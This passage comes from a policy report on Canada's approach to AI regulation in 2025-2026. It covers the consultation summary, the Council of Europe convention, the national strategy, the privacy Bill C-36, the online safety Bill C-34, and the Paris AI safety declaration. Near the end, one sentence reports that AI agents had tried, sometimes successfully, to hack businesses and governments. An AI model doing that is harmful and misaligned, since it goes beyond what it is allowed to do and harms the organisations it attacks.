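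The summary lists "transparent governance and risk-based regulation" among the main themes. Many members of the public wanted strict rules for generative AI and penalties for companies that broke them. In their submissions, government organisations called for human rights assessments, mandatory transparency and independent oversight. Those requests resemble the convention's duties on risk assessment and supervision, although ISED did not draw the connection.

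Two law professors at the University of Ottawa objected to the summary for nearly opposite reasons. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, thought the summary hid the experts' disagreements about regulation. Some task force members wanted to move quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow the use of AI, hurt Canadian companies and cover technology that Canada did not control.

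In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa found that the body of the consultation summary included repeated calls from the public for meaningful regulation, but its conclusion stressed certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She argued that without a framework for accountability and oversight, these were "basically soft-law and self-regulation". She called the result a "rather convenient consensus" around the direction the government had probably already chosen.

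Geist's comparison has a weakness, since he also used AI to summarise the expert reports. Scassa still took it seriously, and credited ISED with publishing the reports and survey data that made such checks possible. Her own criticism is easier to verify because it rests on the wording of ISED's document. Both criticisms could be right, since the public could want firmer rules than the conclusion suggests while the experts remained divided over them.

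Neither professor discussed the convention. Geist remained wary of haste, telling the House industry committee in March 2026 that the pressure to regulate AI quickly was "understandable but risky" (Geist 2026, *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*).

### Silence on ratification

Few people in this debate connected a new AI law with the convention. Neither Solomon nor Global Affairs Canada appears to have said publicly between May 2025 and early 2026 whether or when Canada would ratify it. In June 2025 BetaKit listed the treaty among Trudeau's efforts to set limits on AI and contrasted them with the new government's approach, but the reporter, not Solomon, made that comparison.

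Solomon and Mark Schaan, the industry department's associate deputy minister, appeared before the House ethics committee on 5 February 2026. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Schaan whether Canada should help lay the foundations for an international AI treaty. Schaan cited an international network of AI safety institutes, a digital agreement with Germany and support for outside researchers, but did not mention the treaty that Canada had already signed (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

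This is weak evidence that the government had lost interest in ratifying, because Thériault was asking about an agreement to control superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), and the convention has no rules specific to it. Still, Schaan would have known the background well, since he told the committee that he had developed Canada's first regulatory approach to AI.

Schaan said it was "an open debate" whether Canada needed general AI legislation, and that there was "extraordinary room" to deal with harms through existing regulators. Examiners of medical devices could learn to judge devices that use AI, and privacy law could require companies to tell people which personal information an automated system had used in a decision about them. He also praised the government's voluntary code for companies that develop or use generative AI. Ottawa could present a mix like this as its "other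 appropriate measures" under the private-actor clause, though Schaan did not suggest doing so.

The government's own use of AI received less attention. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, told Solomon that the tax agency's chatbot had cost $18 million and given wrong information 66 percent of the time. Solomon pointed to the Treasury Board's rules and its public register of hundreds of government uses of AI. Barrett also asked him to guarantee that departments would keep audit trails for their AI systems. Solomon replied that departments kept records "of business value" but not transitory ones.

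That answer would fall short of Article 14 of the convention, which requires record-keeping for systems that may significantly affect human rights, regardless of business value.

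## Privacy and online safety bills in place of an AI act, 2026

On 4 June 2026, eight months after Solomon opened his consultation, the government published its national AI strategy, *AI for All*. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) promises to modernise privacy law for businesses and introduce online safety laws, but it does not promise an AI law that applies across sectors.

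Most of the other protections in the strategy are programmes rather than rules. The government would spend $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would track new risks and test AI models. The government would also create a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" to help buyers recognise trustworthy products, and would work on ways to label AI-generated content, such as watermarks. By comparison, it set aside $500 million for a regional programme that helps businesses adopt and sell AI, and $700 million for computing power for smaller companies. It wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent.

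The tone had changed since Solomon warned in 2025 about "over-indexing" on regulation. Ministers now wrote that trust "is not a brake on innovation", and cited a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. They acknowledged that AI would make important decisions about people in hiring, lending, health care and public services. But the actions they listed did not include a general duty to assess such systems before using them.

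The strategy never mentions the convention, a binding treaty that Canada had signed sixteen months earlier. Its chapter on international partnerships cites two earlier occasions when Canada led on AI governance, the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and the Global Partnership on AI, and lists cooperation with eleven countries and the EU. The strategy is mostly about the economy, so the omission does not prove that the government had dropped ratification, but a government preparing to ratify would have had an obvious place to mention the treaty in that chapter.

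### Bill C-36

The government tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and replace the privacy rules in the 25-year-old Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. This was the third attempt at reform, after Bill C-11 in 2020 and Bill C-27 in 2022.

This time the government left out the AI act. The law firm WeirFoulds calls AI regulation "effectively unbundled" from privacy. But Bill C-36 keeps some rules on automated decision systems. Organisations would have to disclose that they use these systems and explain them to the people affected. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Bill C-27 would also have required disclosure.

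The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes in *Bill C-36* (2026) that the bill recognises a fundamental right to privacy. The bill also covers inferred information, meaning what a company predicts or works out about someone. This matters for AI because a system can guess a person's health or income from data that reveals neither directly. People could see and correct their information and in some cases have it deleted. A company that used information to make a decision about someone would have to keep it long enough for that person to see it and challenge the decision.

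The bill also lets companies use data without consent in more cases. One new exception applies when a company has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs any foreseeable harm to the individual. To use this exception, the company would have to carry out a privacy impact assessment, reduce the harms it found and keep records for the regulator. It could not rely on the exception to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

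The regulator could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue. People could also sue for damages, but generally only after the regulator or a court had found against the company or the company had signed a compliance agreement.

The day after the bill was tabled, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) welcomed its enforcement powers and transparency rule for automated decisions, but said broad exceptions for business weakened both. It also said several of the advertised benefits restated existing law, including limits on surveillance pricing (using personal data to set the price each customer sees). Tamir Israel, who directs the association's privacy and technology programme, said the bill offered "scant constraints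 on AI".

That criticism is fair if one expects the bill to replace AIDA, since a privacy law can regulate an AI system only through the personal information the system uses. It is less fair to the provisions on automated decisions, which would give many customers information they have no clear right to now. CIPPIC was more positive overall and called the bill "a major renovation". It wanted the legitimate-interest exception kept narrow, but accepted it in principle as more honest than pretending that people agree to everything companies do with their data.

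### Bill C-34

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, five days before the privacy bill. Most coverage concerned its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) led with the ban. For AI, the more important part is a duty of care that would cover the largest chatbots as well as large social media platforms.

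This duty would require a company to write and follow a digital safety plan. The incentive, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), is that a social media service whose plan satisfied a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could win an exemption from the age ban. The commission could also impose fines in the millions of dollars.

Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that two AI safety advocates supported the chatbot rules but wanted more. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said the rules' effectiveness would depend heavily on how the details were worked out. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said Ottawa would have to go further to address sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

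Much of that detail is still missing, which was also a complaint about AIDA. Geist (2026) complained in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill left dozens of key issues to later regulations and set no criteria for the exemption. One government MP replied in the House that settling everything in the statute would take a 1,500-page bill.

A more practical problem is that the ban could begin before the commission is ready to approve any safety plans. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that by the government's estimates the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Meanwhile, people of all ages might have to prove their age, some with a face scan. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the House heritage committee to delay the ban until the commission could vet the plans.

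Laidlaw also wanted the bill to require safety plans to cover recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), addictive design and content moderation. Her amendment would bring the bill closer to the convention, because recommender systems are among the most widely used forms of AI and can affect public debate. Marc Miller, the minister of identity and culture, told the committee he was "open to amendments". MediaPolicy.ca doubted that this meant much, arguing that ministers always say it.

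### Where the bills stand

In October 2026 MPs debated Bill C-34 and sent it to the heritage committee, which began hearings in the week of 16 November. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year.

Bill C-36 was further behind. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) recorded no debate on the bill after its introduction in June and still listed it at second reading in late August. By late October, Geist (2026) listed privacy reform among the subjects Parliament was debating.

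Both bills are more likely to pass than AIDA was, because the Liberals now hold a majority in the House. But Geist counted seven steps between the tabling of Bill C-36 and its taking full effect, and he expected no substantive change for Canadians until 2030 or later. He attributed much of the delay to the decision to create a new regulator.

### The argument over the regulator

Bill C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission. Bill C-36 would enlarge it into the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and give it the Privacy Commissioner's current authority over private-sector privacy. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* says that Bill C-36 drops the separate tribunal proposed in Bill C-27.

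Privacy experts objected to handing privacy oversight to a new commission more than to almost anything else in Bill C-36. The Privacy Commissioner is an independent officer of Parliament, while cabinet would appoint the new commission. CIPPIC called the change "troubling". David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, argued on Geist's podcast that it was an unnecessary risk. Geist thought it was the bill's biggest mistake because the commission did not yet exist and had already been assigned too much work.

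The campaign group OpenMedia objected in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investors to Canada. AIDA's commissioner would have been in a similar position.

Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reported that some experts praised the plan. A single body could deal with a chatbot that both mishandles personal data and endangers children, whereas two regulators might each wait for the other to act. In September, Solomon affirmed at the ALL IN technology conference in Montreal that the regulator would have "teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). His assurance addresses doubts about the commission's powers, but its critics were mostly worried about its independence.

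Appointment by cabinet does not settle whether the commission is independent, since cabinet also appoints federal judges. It matters more whether a minister can direct the commission's decisions, cut its budget or dismiss its members. But Ottawa already has a regulator whose independence few people dispute, and the government has yet to give a convincing reason for taking this work away from that regulator.

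### How the bills compare with the convention

CIPPIC and the CCLA assessed Bill C-36 as privacy law and did not compare it with the convention. The comparison that follows is therefore this report's inference from how lawyers and advocates describe the two bills.

The bills match the convention most closely on privacy. The convention requires states to protect personal data throughout the life of an AI system, and for most commercial uses Bill C-36 would do so more firmly than current law. The exceptions that concern the CCLA would weaken this protection, but probably not enough to breach the convention, which leaves the standards to domestic and international privacy law. The convention also requires states to take account of children's particular needs, and both bills do this.

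The match with the convention is only partial on transparency and remedies. A customer refused a loan by a bank's software could learn that the bank used it, get an explanation, and complain to a regulator that can issue orders. Article 14 of the convention calls for much the same. CIPPIC makes a good argument that the limits on lawsuits are unfair, but it matters less here because Article 14 requires an effective remedy and a way to complain, not a right to sue before the regulator has acted.

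Bill C-36 would not help the job applicant rejected by a retailer's software. Like the current act, it covers applicants only at federally regulated businesses, so she would still depend on provincial law.

Risk assessment is a larger gap, because Article 16 of the convention is not limited to systems that use personal data. The assessments in Bill C-36 deal with personal information, and a company would need one mainly when it relied on the legitimate-interest exception or sent data abroad. If an internet provider used AI to decide which neighbourhoods to upgrade first, working only from maps and property values, the system could leave poorer or largely immigrant areas until last. The company would not have to assess the system under the privacy bill, because it would not use anyone's personal information.

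Bill C-34 would fill part of that gap. Its digital safety plans are a form of risk management and would cover some of the companies whose systems reach the most people. They would not cover the software that sorts job applications, insurance claims or tenants. AIDA would have required risk assessments for at least some of this software, under the classes Champagne proposed in 2023. For companies outside social media and chatbots, the two bills together would therefore do less than AIDA would have.

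The government's plans protect democracy unevenly. It promised in the strategy to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference, and Bill C-34 could make platforms change what their algorithms promote. Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor, argued for this to Conservative MPs by asking, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" But the CCLA pointed out that Bill C-36 still doesn't subject federal political parties to any meaningful privacy law. A party could use AI to profile voters and tailor messages to them with less legal oversight than a shop, even though this could plainly affect an election.

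The most serious omission is public authorities, because the convention's firm duties fall on them. Neither bill is designed to regulate how the immigration department, the tax agency or the police use AI. The CCLA also complained that Bill C-36 provides no oversight of police's growing use of data held by private companies. In the strategy, the government promised to keep humans involved in important decisions when it uses its own AI systems, and to continue its review of the Privacy Act, the law on personal information in federal hands. Until that review leads to a bill, federal departments remain subject to the existing act and the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions.

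Bill C-36 would take away only the Privacy Commissioner's authority over the private sector, so it matters less to Article 26 of the convention than the protests might suggest. He would still supervise departments under the Privacy Act, and Ottawa could name him as an independent overseer for government AI, as the article requires, if it widened his mandate beyond personal information. For companies, Ottawa would have to rely on the new commission, and other parties to the convention could reasonably ask about the commission's links to the AI minister.

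The bills would therefore be most useful to Canada in its declaration on private companies, where it could list them among its "other appropriate measures". Even there, timing limits their value. If Canada ratified in 2027 and Geist's estimate is right, its first report to the other parties, due within two years, would describe a privacy law not yet fully in effect.

### Declarations abroad, autumn 2026

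While the bills were pending, Canada joined two non-binding international statements on AI, a joint statement at the United Nations in September and a declaration launched in Paris in November. On 23 September, Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety. He had met his foreign counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

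The government announced on 9 November that it had backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also joined, as did ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) presented the declaration in the context of growing alarm about AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments.

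The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things went wrong. Signatories also promised to disclose what the most capable models, known as frontier models, can do and the risks they pose, and to develop common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

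Champagne's amendments to AIDA would have put some duties of this kind into law. Some developers have instead promised similar measures voluntarily, but two of the largest have promised nothing under the declaration. Ottawa could still cite the declaration as a voluntary measure under the convention's private-actor clause, though it would not help a person challenge a government department's decision.

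The government's interest in frontier AI was growing, however. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026), published the day after the Paris declaration was announced, reports that Solomon voiced concern about the most advanced systems and called Canadians' safety the "number one priority". Geist's list of digital subjects before Parliament in late October had included AI regulation as well as privacy and social media.

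privacylawyer.ca (2026), a blog on Canadian privacy law, had predicted in August that the government would bring in an AI bill and put the same commission in charge of it. This was one lawyer's guess, but a plausible one, since Ottawa had already designed the commission to take on a second statute before the first had passed.
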